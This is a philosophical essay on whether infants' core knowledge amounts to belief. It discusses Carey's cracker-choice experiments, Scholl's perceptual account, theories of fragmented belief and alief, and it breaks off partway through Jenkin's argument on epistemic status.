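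If all the premises are true, the argument shows that infants don't know the principles and that their expectations about particular objects, which are outputs of the core system, are not beliefs either. Someone could accept the first conclusion and reject the second, holding that a core system works automatically and then supplies the infant with a belief. Butterfill rejects this compromise for adults as well. In the slides for *Inferential Isolation Is a Barrier to Understanding Cognitive Development*, he argues that a core system's outputs are not available in thought, though he calls it a compelling idea that only the system's internal representations are isolated. If he is right, core representations could not contribute to later knowledge by serving as premises.

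Refuting the Simple View would not establish its rival, the Core Knowledge View. In his notes *What Is Core Knowledge?*, Butterfill complains that Carey and Spelke's list of features gives no reason to predict that a baby will look for an object but not reach for it. He thinks the Simple View is clear but wrong, and that the Core Knowledge View is too vague to predict the limits that refute the Simple View. He proposes that we stop treating core knowledge as one kind of state. Some of it may be broadly perceptual and some broadly motor, and each kind might have limits that psychologists can already explain.

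## The views that core systems deliver concepts or perceptions

If Butterfill is right, the outputs of core systems are not beliefs, but his argument leaves open what else they might be. They might contain concepts, the parts that make up thoughts. Or they might be perceptions, so that a baby sees a ball as a solid, lasting thing in much the same way as she sees it as red. The first view puts core knowledge closer to belief. By Davies's criterion, a belief consists of concepts that the believer has, so outputs without concepts would not be beliefs. Perceptions constantly lead to beliefs but are not usually beliefs themselves, since the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

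### Carey's two arguments

Susan Carey, who drew up the list of core features with Spelke, has been the main defender of the first answer, that core representations have conceptual content. She gives two reasons for it in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey 2011).

Carey's first reason is that sensory terms can't express what core systems represent. Suppose a baby watches a toy duck slide behind a screen. In sensory terms, a yellow patch loses its front edge, shrinks and disappears. The baby could learn that a similar patch usually grows back on the other side. Carey argues that this generalisation, however reliable, would be about patches and not the object. She thinks that no combination of places, paths, shapes and colours can capture goals, agents or approximate numbers either.

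Infants' expectations about hiding and containment appear together, which supports her view. Two-month-olds have seen things pass behind other things thousands of times, but have rarely seen anyone put a solid object into a container. If they were learning regularities among patches one by one, they should learn about hiding first.

Abstract content is not enough for belief, however. The language system in Stich's example stores rules about categories such as nouns and verbs, which also cannot be defined in sensory terms, but speakers cannot reason from those rules. Carey's second reason is more relevant because it concerns how the rest of the mind can use a core system's output. She holds that core representations are centrally accessible. Infants can keep them in working memory, which stores information briefly while people think, and use them to decide what to do.

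### The cracker experiments

Carey's main example comes from a study of how infants choose between two hidden amounts of food. Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002), in *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, tested 124 infants aged about ten or twelve months. Each sat on the floor a metre from an experimenter, who showed that two containers were empty and then put crackers into them one at a time. The containers were too tall for the infant to see inside. After the crackers were in place, the infant could crawl to either container. Each infant chose only once, so none could learn from earlier trials.

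| Crackers in the two containers | Ten-month-olds who chose more | Twelve-month-olds who chose more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| 2 and 4 | – | 8 of 16 |
| 3 and 6 | 6 of 16 (both ages together) | |

The infants did no better than chance whenever one container held more than three crackers. The ratio between the amounts cannot explain this, because they failed at two versus four and three versus six but succeeded at one versus two, which has the same ratio, and at two versus three, which has a harder one.

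Feigenson and her colleagues also tested less interesting explanations. When the crackers lay in full view on trays, 13 of 16 infants chose six over three, so they did want more than three. In another test, the experimenter lowered each cracker, lifted it out, waved it and lowered it again, so that presenting one cracker and two took as long as presenting two and four. Still, 12 of 16 infants chose two crackers over one. The same proportion chose two crackers over one cracker and a wave of the empty hand, which suggests that they were not just going where more had happened. With so few infants, the last two results fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

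The infants seemed to choose by the total amount of cracker rather than the number of pieces. Twelve of 16 chose one huge cracker over two ordinary ones that together had half its area, although this result also fell just short of significance. When the total areas were equal, only six of 16 chose the two crackers.

The researchers concluded that infants open an object file, a temporary mental record, for each cracker. The file includes the cracker's size, and infants can keep up to three files for each container and compare the totals. The limit seems to apply to each set separately, since infants who succeeded with two and three were tracking five crackers in all. Adult rhesus monkeys choosing between boxes of apple slices showed a similar pattern, with a limit of four. They chose four slices over three, but not eight over three.

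This is better evidence of access than a long look. The infants compared two amounts of food they could no longer see, and used the comparison to decide where to crawl. Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, adds that infants use the same kind of record to work out whether everything that went into a container has come out again. But both uses involve getting hold of hidden things. Evans's rat example suggests also changing what the infant wants, by testing whether she would go to the container with less food if that were the only way to get a favourite toy.

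The infants' failure to choose six crackers over three also needs explaining. Infants of six months can already tell eight dots from sixteen, using the core system for approximate number. If ten-month-olds could use everything their core systems represent, they should have succeeded. Perhaps they represented the approximate number of crackers but could not use it to choose, which would be a striking case of isolation.

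However, the infants may never have formed an estimate of the number. Spelke reports recordings of electrical brain activity in infants and adults looking at dots. When there were one to three dots, the response grew with the number. When there were eight to 24, it did not grow with the number but still reflected changes in it. She concludes that people can attend to individual objects or to the set as a whole, but not to both at once. An experimenter who holds up crackers one at a time and says "Look at this" probably encourages infants to attend to the individual crackers, so the failure is weak evidence of isolation.

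### Concepts without beliefs

Carey also argues that core representations are conceptual because different core systems combine their outputs. For example, infants represent objects in relation to the goals of agents, and their expectations about what caused an event depend on whether an agent or an inert object was involved. Butterfill (2011), in *Infants' representations of causation*, questions whether this shows that infants have a general understanding of causes, since separate modules might each be sensitive to causes in their own domain. On one theory of speech perception, for instance, people identify speech sounds by working out which mouth movements produced them. Speech perception would then be sensitive to causes, but it would not give the listener a concept of cause that she could use elsewhere.

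Carey accepts that Butterfill could be right, but she offers evidence for a general concept of cause. She points out that children form new causal expressions early in their third year, such as "eat the baby" for "feed the baby", and that they apply the construction widely from the start, without first misunderstanding it for months. This is good evidence that two-year-olds who can talk have a general concept of cause, but weaker evidence that infants do.

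Even if Carey is right about concepts, infants may not believe everything their core systems represent. She distinguishes symbols that are active in the mind from content that is only implicit in how the mind works. In the cracker experiment, each object file is a symbol for a cracker, but the number two is only implicit in the process that opens a second file when a second cracker appears. So if the infant has any belief here, it is that this cracker and that cracker are in the container, not that there are two of them.

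The same applies to the principle that solid things do not pass through one another. Butterfill reads Carey as distinguishing two senses in which someone might know such a principle. A person knows it in the first sense if her ability to track objects relies on its being roughly true. The second sense requires that she can use it as her reason for doing something. Toddlers' failures in searching for hidden objects suggest that they do not yet know the principle in this second sense. So on Carey's 2011 view, the outputs of core systems are good candidates for beliefs but the principles are not.

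### Could a picture be a premise?

Carey suspected that all core representations are iconic. Roughly, each part of an iconic representation represents part of what the whole represents. One corner of a photograph of a cow might show an ear, whereas no word in "the cow is asleep" stands for a piece of the cow. Her clearest case is approximate number. The representation of two is a smaller quantity than the representation of three and is contained within it, as on a number line.

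Carey's evidence about the other systems is less direct. The infants compared total amounts of cracker, so their object files must have included the size of each one. A file could record size as a symbol with a measurement attached, but Carey thinks the file is more plausibly like a small picture. She also suggests that infants might replay an event in their minds like a film, which would help to explain why, in many looking-time experiments, they seem to work out only afterwards that something was wrong. She calls the general claim a guess.

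If she is right, it may be harder for core representations to serve as premises. Gauker (2011) argues in *Concepts Are Not Icons* that iconic representations cannot be concepts. The concept of a ball can combine with a representation of any particular thing to form the thought that it is a ball. Pictures of a red ball and a blue ball do not represent what the two have in common. Gauker thinks infants may simply imagine how events will unfold. An infant who expects two objects behind a screen could be picturing two objects without judging that each is an object or that they are different.

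Carey replies that a representation can be conceptual without being like language. In her view, what a symbol represents depends on its causes and its role in the mind, so an image with the right causes and role could mean *object*. This seems fair, but it leaves open how much reasoning such images would allow. Iconic representations can support some inferences. A walker whose map shows the mill north of the church and the church north of the pond can tell that the mill is north of the pond. But it is hard to see how an ordinary map could show that either the mill or the church has burned down, or that the bridge will close if it rains.

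The infant in the cracker experiment needs only the simpler kind of inference, because she can compare two sets of images directly. Comparison alone would not let her combine the images with a belief about something quite different. Carey thinks language helps, because children who form representations in another format can integrate core concepts with the rest of what they can say. On her account, an infant might have conceptual states that guide several actions but still lack the inferential promiscuity that Stich required.

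### Object files and vision

The three-item limit also supports the view that core object knowledge is a form of vision, since adults have a similar limit when they track moving things. In one common task, an adult watches a group of identical shapes, some of which flash. The shapes then move around, and at the end she has to pick out the ones that flashed.

One theory explains how people do this with object indexes, which work like pointing fingers. An index attaches to an object and stays with it as it moves, without describing it. A person can then open an object file for the indexed object and store details such as its colour and size. Feigenson and Carey (2003) explain that a limited supply of indexes restricts how many objects someone can attend to at once, and therefore how many files she can open. The limit is about three for adults, and it would be the same for the infants in the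 cracker experiment if they used the same mechanism.

Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, develops this comparison by proposing that some core knowledge grows out of mid-level vision and attention, or may even be identical to them. Mid-level vision organises a scene into surfaces and objects and tracks them over time, including when they pass behind other things. On this account, infants expect objects to be solid and lasting because they see them that way, and they do not need a theory about objects.

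The comparison has led to discoveries about both infants and adults. Researchers knew that infants have trouble tracking things that do not hold together, such as a pile of sand, and then found that adults do too. They also found that an adult's object file is disrupted when an object splits in two. This led some of the same researchers to test infants with a cracker that split in two, and the infants lost track of how much there was.

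Scholl gives a similar example about containers. When an object goes into an upright container, infants tend to remember its width, which determines whether it will fit. Adults are also better at noticing changes that affect fit when an object is inside a container than when it is behind a screen. Research on agents fits the pattern. Adults cannot help seeing one moving shape as chasing another, but the impression disappears if the chaser does not pursue its target rationally.

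The match is not perfect. Infants respond to whether one character helps or hinders another, but nobody has yet shown that vision itself represents helping. The effect of language is a more serious problem. Infants who otherwise fail to infer two objects from the duck and the shoe succeed if they hear a different word for each. Scholl himself regards mid-level vision as largely encapsulated from language, so it is unclear why words would help.

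Adult vision also seems to do more than core knowledge. For example, it can work out the shape of something under a cloth, an ability that most accounts of core knowledge leave out. Scholl thinks further research may remove some of the mismatches, but he admits that the rest are a problem for his proposal unless there is a principled way to predict where infants and adults should match.

If Scholl is right about objects, core representations of objects are not beliefs, although they could be excellent grounds for beliefs. An adult who sees a ball roll behind a sofa can judge that the ball is there and use this judgement for any purpose. Whether an infant can also make this judgement is a separate question. The results with crackers do not settle it, because visual memory might guide her crawling without her judging anything.

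### How much can perception represent?

The visual account conflicts with Carey's first argument if perception can represent only sensory qualities. Burge (2011), in *Border Crossings*, argues that it can represent more. Carey discussed the idea that perception cannot represent an object as the same one seen earlier or as continuing to exist while out of sight. Burge replies that a creature can perceive something as an object without representing it in either of these ways. It only has to be able to track the thing by coordinating what it sees now with perceptual memory and anticipation of what it will see next.

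Burge thinks the argument confuses the principles by which perception works with what it represents. A visual system might anticipate that a ball will come out from behind a box without representing that objects persist. Even insects, which plausibly have no concepts, combine what they see from moment to moment, for example to perceive a constant colour as the light changes.

Carey agrees with Burge that some representations of objects are perceptual, and that her argument about content does not show that infants' representations are anything more. That argument therefore does little to separate concepts from perceptions. Her case for concepts depends instead on how widely infants can use the representations that their core systems deliver. She cites their links to representations of causes and agents, and their use in comparing amounts. Burge also asked for a better account of what makes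 a process of inference central.

### Spelke's position in the middle

Spelke now says she was wrong to think that infants grasp objects through the same kind of thinking adults use when they reason about them, and that Scholl's research was decisive. Adults turned out to have the infants' system too, and it works unconsciously and under limits on attention that do not apply to conscious reasoning. In her view, core systems work automatically, as perception does, but they represent abstract concepts, as thought does, so she did not conclude that they are perceptual.

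Her objection to Scholl is strongest for places and people. A rat has to remember a destination it cannot see and the paths that lead there. Someone who watches two people together can learn how they are related and remember it after they leave. It would be odd to call either ability seeing. Navigation also involves the hippocampus, a part of the brain that scientists usually associate with memory and planning. Scholl points out that adults' object files can last at least eight seconds, and possibly much longer, so perception is not confined to the present moment. This helps his case for objects, but it doesn't show that remembering the way home is a kind of perception.

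Another way to draw the border is by the format of the representations. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2022) that perception is iconic, while conceptual thought has a format more like language. Carey (2024), in *The role of language in transcending core knowledge*, uses format in a similar way and places core knowledge, as Spelke describes it, on the perceptual side. In 2011 she had suspected that core representations were iconic, but she did not think this stopped them from being conceptual.

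Spelke replies that format does not separate perception from thought. She compares vision to the graphics engine for an animated film, which generates pictures from a program, a format more like language. Core systems and conscious thought may also combine picture-like and language-like formats. When a rat reaches an unexpected barrier, for example, its brain runs through possible routes before it moves. Each route consists of separate places, like words in a sentence, but together the places simulate a whole journey.

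Spelke prefers to distinguish core knowledge by the fact that it is fixed and unconscious. She suggests that it may depend on evolutionarily older structures beneath the cortex. One piece of evidence is that newborns see a partly hidden rod as a single object only if it moves in rapid jumps, a kind of motion associated with one of these structures. But she knows of no study that has recorded activity in these structures while infants or chicks did a task that reveals core knowledge.

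Spelke holds that core systems contribute to what people believe, and also that they are modular and unconscious. The first claim is compatible with modularity, since Fodor's modules deliver results that the rest of the mind can use. That claim is harder to reconcile with the argument in her book that people cannot explicitly access core knowledge, but she also writes that core knowledge supports inference and action and that explicit concepts build on it.

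Stich's distinction between causing a belief and being a premise for it can reconcile these claims. Like the state behind depth perception in his example, a core system might help cause a belief, perhaps by activating an ordinary perception. Spelke suggests that core systems do activate perceptual representations in the cortex. On this reading, people can believe what a core system has led them to perceive, but they never believe the system's own output. The drawback is that when Spelke says core knowledge supports inference, she cannot mean that people use it as a premise in conscious reasoning.

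An experiment by Yi Lin and Moira Dillon may challenge Spelke's claim that core knowledge is inaccessible. They showed adults two connected lines and asked them to click where the next point should go. Adults who were told that the lines were part of a path continued it in a zigzag, while those told that the lines were edges of an object placed the point to complete a parallelogram. So a few words were enough to bring out either the geometry people use to navigate or the geometry they use for shapes. Spelke notes that the words might activate core knowledge directly or first activate explicit concepts that build on it. Only the direct route would count against her claim, and even then, responding to a word is less demanding than reasoning from a premise.

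### One kind of core system or two?

The answer may differ between systems. According to Spelke, two of her critics, Liu and Xu, argue that the systems for objects and number resemble perception, while those for agents and social beings resemble belief.

Part of their evidence comes from the experiments in which adults and children set core principles aside after seeing them broken. Participants gave up principles about agents more readily than principles about objects. When a character took a needlessly long route, participants accepted it, suggested that the character liked jumping, and applied what they had learned to new characters. When a ball seemed to pass through a wall, they were more likely to explain it away, for instance by suggesting there was a gap.

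Infants' expectations about people also vary with experience. Those who hear only one language expect speakers of different languages to like different foods, while infants from bilingual homes expect them to like the same ones. Three-month-olds can learn either that someone is reaching for a particular object or for a particular place, depending on what they have seen her do.

Spelke answers that a fixed system can still support flexible learning. If the core system for agents represents goals in general, it can help an infant learn any particular goal without itself changing. Scholl's work on chasing raises another difficulty for Liu and Xu's division. It suggests that adults see some facts about agents as automatically as they see objects, so the division may apply within the agent system as well as between systems. Liu and Xu suggest testing whether people go back to the core principles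 when a second task occupies their attention. If people did so for objects but not for agents, the result would support the division.

Most of this evidence concerns how easily expectations change, which is a matter of encapsulation. It may bear on whether core states can be justified, as the philosopher Zoe Jenkin argues they can, but it does not show what else infants can do with them. A study by Ashley Thomas and colleagues comes closer to showing this. Twelve-month-olds watched their parent imitate one of two puppets. When a voice then called their name, they looked to the puppet their parent had imitated, but not if a stranger had done the imitating. In a variation, infants expected a puppet that had called them by name to respond when their own parent was upset. These infants seem to draw several conclusions from who is close to whom, much as someone with beliefs about her family would.

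But the conclusions are all about social relationships, and the experimenters measured them by where infants looked. When infants are offered objects, ten-month-olds are more willing to take one from someone whose speech or singing suggests a familiar social partner, while younger infants will take one from anybody. Younger infants may see no reason to be choosy. If they do have a reason, though, what they know about people does not yet affect what they do with objects, and even the most belief-like core system would fall short of Butterfill's standard.

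## The view that human belief is itself divided

Adults may fall short of that standard too. They forget things when they need them, hold opinions that contradict one another and act against what they sincerely say. Some philosophers and psychologists think this is how belief normally works. In their view, a person's beliefs fall into separate sets, called fragments, and only some fragments guide her at any one time. This view threatens the case against counting core knowledge as belief. If states that are clearly beliefs often fail to combine, a baby may believe that a hidden toy is behind a screen even though her representation of it fails to combine with her other information.

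### A street and a railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must be at least 50 degrees apart.

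Lewis accepted that he had believed each of the three claims, but denied that he had ever believed their conjunction. One fragment of his beliefs included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the claim that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, but he used them in different situations, so he never reasoned from both together. As soon as he repaired the division, he came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

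In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) works out how someone with these beliefs would behave. When asked which way is north, this person points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. To get from the street to the track, or back, he always sets off at right angles to the one he is leaving.

Egan argues that crediting the man in the example with a single, contradictory set of beliefs might seem simpler but does not fit his behaviour. It is hard to say how a person would act if he thought that Princeton had an impossible layout, but he might choose directions at random or give up. The man instead acts sensibly on one picture of the town in one place and on a different picture in another. Egan therefore compares a person's beliefs to an atlas, an image he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. The person uses one map at a time, and the maps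 need not agree.

### Jack's neighbour

A belief can also be hard to use even when it contradicts nothing else the person believes. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name.

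If Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be unable to answer either. Elga and Rayo compare his memory to a telephone directory. Looking up Beatrice Ogden's number by her name is easy, but anyone who has only the number would have to read hundreds of pages to find her name.

They propose to describe people like Jack with an access table, which lists situations and the information a person can use in each. Jack's table lists the information about Beatrice for when he hears a name and has to give an apartment, but nothing relevant for when he hears an apartment number and has to give a name.

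But access tables work equally well for states that few people would call beliefs. Elga and Rayo discuss a patient with a visual disorder who could not say how a slot was tilted or hold up a card at the same angle, but who turned the card correctly as she reached to post it through the slot. Her table, like Jack's, shows information that is available for one task but not for another. A baby who looks longer when a hidden toy fails to reappear, but does not search for it, would have a table of this form too.

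Elga and Rayo would credit a person with a belief if her table predicts enough of what we ordinarily expect from someone who has it. Jack does well by this standard. Once he has heard Beatrice's name, he can deliver her post, direct a visitor to her door or work out which of his other neighbours live near her. The patient can use the tilt of the slot to guide her hand, but apparently for little else. Elga and Rayo decline to endorse the principle that a person believes whatever information she can use in at least one situation, so they do not conclude that all of these people have beliefs.

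Egan warns that if theorists could assign a separate set of beliefs, or fragment, to every kind of behaviour, they could fit any behaviour without explaining it. They could give the baby a fragment that guides only her gaze, and her core representation would automatically count as a belief. Norby goes further in *Against fragmentation*, arguing that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, does not pick out anything psychological.

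Elga and Rayo answer the worry by requiring that the situations in a table be broad enough for the table to describe the person's behavior systematically. A fragment that guides only gaze would probably fail this requirement, since attributing it would only restate the looking times. So a careful version of the fragmented view still needs some standard for how widely a person must be able to use a belief, even if that standard is lower than Stich's or Butterfill's.

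### Why compartments can be useful

Dividing beliefs into compartments helps anyone with limited time and attention. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore does not need her beliefs about the layout of New Brunswick. She can get around well with only her beliefs about Baltimore in mind, but would do very badly with only those about New Brunswick.

In *Seeing and believing*, Egan (2008) argues that this advantage can remain even in a mind with unlimited processing power. Some of the processes that give people beliefs, perhaps including perception, are fallible in ways people cannot simply correct. If everything these processes produced spread at once through the whole mind, a single error could distort many other beliefs and misdirect a great deal of behaviour. Keeping the unreliable beliefs separate limits how far such errors spread.

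Suppose that someone has strong evidence that a bridge is safe, but a process she can't control leads her to think that it isn't. With a unified mind, she might reject the evidence altogether, but with a divided one she may accept it in at least some situations. Egan's argument shows that division can be better than unity when unity would mean being wrong everywhere, but not that it is better than correcting the error where that is possible.

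This makes it harder to draw conclusions from the isolation of core representations. Core systems are fast and usually right, but they are sometimes wrong, as they are about magnets. The representations they produce are therefore the kind that Egan would want to keep separate. Even if these representations were beliefs, they might have limited influence, because a well-designed mind would restrict them.

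### The warehouse fire

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) defend a psychological version of the view. They think people store information in separate fragments and normally revise only one fragment at a time. They reject the popular picture of a "web of belief", in which a person's beliefs all form one consistent network that guides everything she does. On their view, the same belief may have copies in several fragments, and the more copies it has, the harder it is to change. A contradiction within a fragment prompts the person to revise that fragment, but a contradiction between fragments need not prompt any revision.

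On this account, a person's surroundings largely determine which fragment she uses. For example, someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a new café will store it with other things she learned there and recall it faster when something reminds her of the café.

Part of their evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Participants read thirteen messages, one at a time, about a warehouse fire. They read in the fifth message that the room where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. One group read in the next message that this was wrong, while another did not find out until the end. After ten minutes on a different task, participants answered questions about the fire, such as why it had spread so quickly and what might have caused the toxic fumes.

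Ninety per cent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas. One participant attributed the fumes to "burning paint". On average, participants drew 4.9 of a possible ten inferences that fitted the false information. When asked, over 90 per cent of those who had read the correction immediately after the false information could recall it, as could everyone who had read it later. The timing of the correction made no difference to how much participants relied on the false information.

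Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original information and the correction. On their account, questions about causes led participants to use the fragment that contained the paint and gas, while questions about the correction led them to use a different one. But the participants may have just been trying to be helpful. Someone who has to explain toxic fumes and can think of no other cause might suggest burning paint without believing there was any.

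Even if the participants did believe the false information, it was far less isolated than core representations seem to be. One participant explained the speed of the fire by saying that oil fires are hard to put out, which combined the false information with existing knowledge about fires. Participants also used the false information to explain the heat and the fumes. So the experiment may show that people do not always bring the right belief to mind, but it gives no reason to doubt that they can reason freely from a belief once they have it in mind.

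Bendaña and Mandelbaum also set a low standard for belief. They require only that a state can be true or false, can take part in inference and can arise from perception. They invite readers who want a stricter standard to replace "belief" with "information". Their theory is about how people store information, so it could be true whether or not core representations count as beliefs.

### Trembling on the glass

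Some mismatches between what people say and what they do may involve something other than belief. The philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who sincerely says that he is safe, but trembles, sweats and wants to get off as soon as possible. In 2008 she proposed that such reactions come from a different kind of state, which she called "alief". Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, explains that aliefs are unconscious and more basic in development than beliefs but, like beliefs, combine with a person's motives to produce behaviour.

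Gendler distinguishes alief from belief because beliefs respond to evidence. If the visitor learned that the glass had cracked, he would immediately stop saying that he was safe, but reassurance from the staff would not stop him trembling. Core representations are also unconscious and appear early, and their principles seem to resist evidence, so on this view they might be aliefs.

Marley-Payne replies that the beliefs people express in words do not always respond to evidence either. He imagines a teenager who would change his mind about how to get a good job if his friends told him the market had changed, but not if his family did, and a student who has to go through a sound proof that there are different sizes of infinity several times before he believes the result. If belief required immediate revision, neither would have the beliefs he expresses, but if some sensitivity to evidence is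 enough, many unspoken states would count as beliefs too.

Thompson objects instead that if the visitor's trembling justifies adding a new kind of state, equally good reasons would justify adding many more. He would first try to explain such cases with the kinds we already have, including unspoken beliefs and Stich's subdoxastic states. The visitor might have an unspoken belief, contrary to what he says, that he is in danger.

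We can use Evans's question about the poisoned rat to decide. If the visitor also called his children back from the walkway and refused to bet on his own safety, an unspoken belief that the walkway was dangerous would explain all of this behaviour. If he only trembled and hurried, the state behind his fear would have very few uses, and we would have little reason to call it a belief. In that case, his trembling would not show that beliefs can be as isolated as core representations.

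### Neither believing nor disbelieving

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something fully, a person must live accordingly and not just endorse it. In an earlier paper, he described a woman, Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that black and white people are equally intelligent. Yet most of her spontaneous reactions are racist. When she helps hire an office manager, black applicants never seem the brightest to her, even when they are.

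Schwitzgebel thinks of a belief as a pattern in how a person tends to act and react. Juliet fits only part of the pattern, so he regards her as in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. One could also call a baby who looks longer but doesn't search an in-between case, although she fits much less of the pattern than Juliet does.

This description leaves out which response a person gives in which situation. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness picks men without beards out of line-ups, but helps draw a man with one. Elga and Rayo point out that we could call both witnesses confused, or say that each believes both that the criminal had a beard and that he didn't, without capturing the difference between them.

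The same is true if we say both witnesses are in between believing and not believing. A baby who looks longer but does not search and one who searches but does not look longer would also both be in between, even though they can use the information for different purposes. Schwitzgebel could list what each baby tends to do, but we would then learn more from the list than from the label.

### Can reflection bring beliefs together?

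The most promising defence of integration is that people can usually bring divided beliefs together by thinking about them. For example, when the power went out during a film, one of Egan's friends went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed mains electricity. The friend already knew why it would not start, and only had to think of it.

Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop this idea into a theory of rational choice. As a person's attention shifts, more of the obvious logical information becomes available to her, and being rational often requires her to think in ways that make her mind more unified. By contrast, a speaker cannot bring her stored grammar into her reasoning, however much attention she pays.

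But reflection has limits even for ordinary beliefs. Juliet has thought about race more carefully than most people. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2026), in *Direct or Indirect Realism?*, review evidence that the intuitive theories people form before they study science, such as the idea that heat is a substance, survive scientific education. In several experiments, scientifically educated adults judged as quickly as they could whether statements were true. They made more mistakes when a scientifically false statement fitted the intuitive theory, and took longer to accept a scientifically true one that conflicted with it. In similar tests, people with Alzheimer's disease gave answers like those of preschool children, which suggests that they had kept the intuitive theories since childhood.

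People can also endorse both sides of a contradiction. Fischer and his colleagues asked 100 people about two incompatible accounts of vision, one saying that seeing an object involves being aware of a mental image of it and the other saying that it does not. At least 40 per cent endorsed each account, and over 20 per cent endorsed both. In their 2026 paper, they report three further studies that support the view that such answers reflect real beliefs.

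A critic might also doubt that reflection affects core representations differently from the state that guided Lewis on Nassau Street. A disoriented adult might notice that she keeps searching the same two corners of a room and start to reason about why. Stich would say that she has formed a new belief, and that the core representation itself has not entered her reasoning. But the critic could reply that reflection may also have given Lewis a new belief, and that the state that had guided him may never have been a belief.

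A better guide is whether the old state changes when the person thinks the matter through. Once Lewis had thought about the whole layout, he no longer believed that the street ran east–west, and presumably he stopped pointing the wrong way. But if Carey and Spelke are right, a physicist who learns about magnets gains a new belief while her core expectation that objects act on each other only by contact stays the same, however much she thinks about magnets.

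On this test, intuitive theories fall between Lewis's beliefs and core representations. Like core representations, they survive reflection, but people can state them and use them in explanations. They may persist partly because of core systems, since psychologists think they derive partly from innate ideas. The defence therefore works best as a claim about what usually happens when someone has two pieces of information in mind and enough time to think. Babies and animals can't follow an instruction to reflect, so an experimenter would have to arrange the situation to bring the information together for them.

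### Butterfill's two wordings

Fragmentation also helps decide between Butterfill's earlier wording, which requires harmony only among currently active states, and his later wording, which requires harmony to emerge eventually.

Lewis's old beliefs satisfied both wordings, but they met the later one only because he eventually noticed the conflict. Butterfill is describing what characteristically happens, so a few people who never notice such a conflict would not refute him. But if Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, conflicts between fragments have no general tendency to disappear, and the later wording would exclude many ordinary beliefs. Butterfill could treat the separation between fragments as an obstacle, like distraction, but the later wording would then require harmony only when the beliefs come together, which is roughly what the earlier wording already requires.

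The earlier wording is therefore easier to defend, but one of Egan's examples, adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is a problem for it. Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. If beliefs about strategy guide both his play and his advice, conflicting beliefs are active at the same time. Butterfill could reply that Ron's play depends on skill rather than beliefs, though Egan thinks beliefs explain it best.

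Another solution is to require harmony only among states active in the same task. But someone who thinks babies have beliefs about hidden objects could then argue that looking and searching are different tasks, so a mismatch between them would prove nothing. It seems better to keep the earlier wording and accept that Ron is a difficult case. It still counts against core representations in adults, because the physicist's belief about magnets and her core expectation would conflict even while both were active.

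### Four kinds of integration

Thompson ranks belief-like states on a single scale of inferential integration, from conscious judgements down to beliefs that a person has not yet worked out. But integration varies in at least four respects, and a state can be well integrated in one and poorly integrated in another. For example, Ron's understanding of chess helps him when he is trying to win, but not when he is trying to help his classmates.

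| | Ordinary belief | Fragmented belief | Core representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which premises does it combine with? | Almost anything else the person believes | Anything else that is active at the time, on any subject | Other core representations in some cases; no clear case of a belief about an unrelated subject |
| Which goals does it serve? | Any goal to which it is relevant | Any relevant goal that arises when the belief is active | A few known goals, such as getting food or finding a hidden object |
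| Does evidence revise it? | Usually, though sometimes slowly | Yes, if the fragment is active when the evidence arrives | Outputs change with what the person perceives, but principles stay fixed, according to Spelke |
| Are conflicts resolved? | Usually, once the person notices them | Often, once the conflicting beliefs are active together | Conflicts with beliefs can persist even when the person knows about them |

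Revision by evidence is the least useful of the four criteria for telling beliefs from core outputs. A baby's expectation that a toy is behind a screen may change as soon as someone lifts the screen, while an adult may keep a mistaken belief for years.

The entries for premises and goals are the least certain because researchers have tried only a few combinations with infants. They could learn more by giving an infant two pieces of information at once, a reason to combine them, and enough time to act. If she failed earlier only because she didn't bring the right belief to mind, these conditions should help her use it. If the information is confined to a core system, she should still fail to combine the two pieces, even though each affects her behaviour on its own.

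## Whether core representations can be justified, and whether belief needs consciousness

Beliefs also differ from many other mental states in that they can be justified or unjustified. Suppose a man on a station platform believes his train has been cancelled. We can ask what his reasons are, and we will think less of his belief if he only guessed. If he can see the word "cancelled" on the departures board, that experience is a good reason for his belief. But it would be odd to ask whether he is justified in having the experience, because that is how the board looks to him.

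Many philosophers therefore think that perceptions can justify beliefs without being justified or unjustified themselves. Laurence BonJour, a critic of this idea, called such states "unjustified justifiers". The name is a little misleading, because it means only that the question of their justification doesn't arise, not that anything is wrong with them.

Philosophers say that a state has an epistemic status if it is either justified or unjustified. If the outputs of core systems have one, they are like beliefs in an important way, even if infants can't use them freely. If they don't, they are more like the way the departures board looks.

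### Jenkin's argument

In *The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition*, Jenkin (2020) argues in four steps that the outputs of the core object system have an epistemic status.

1. If a mental state is based on epistemic reasons, it has an epistemic status.
2. The core object system produces its outputs by applying stored constraints to its inputs.
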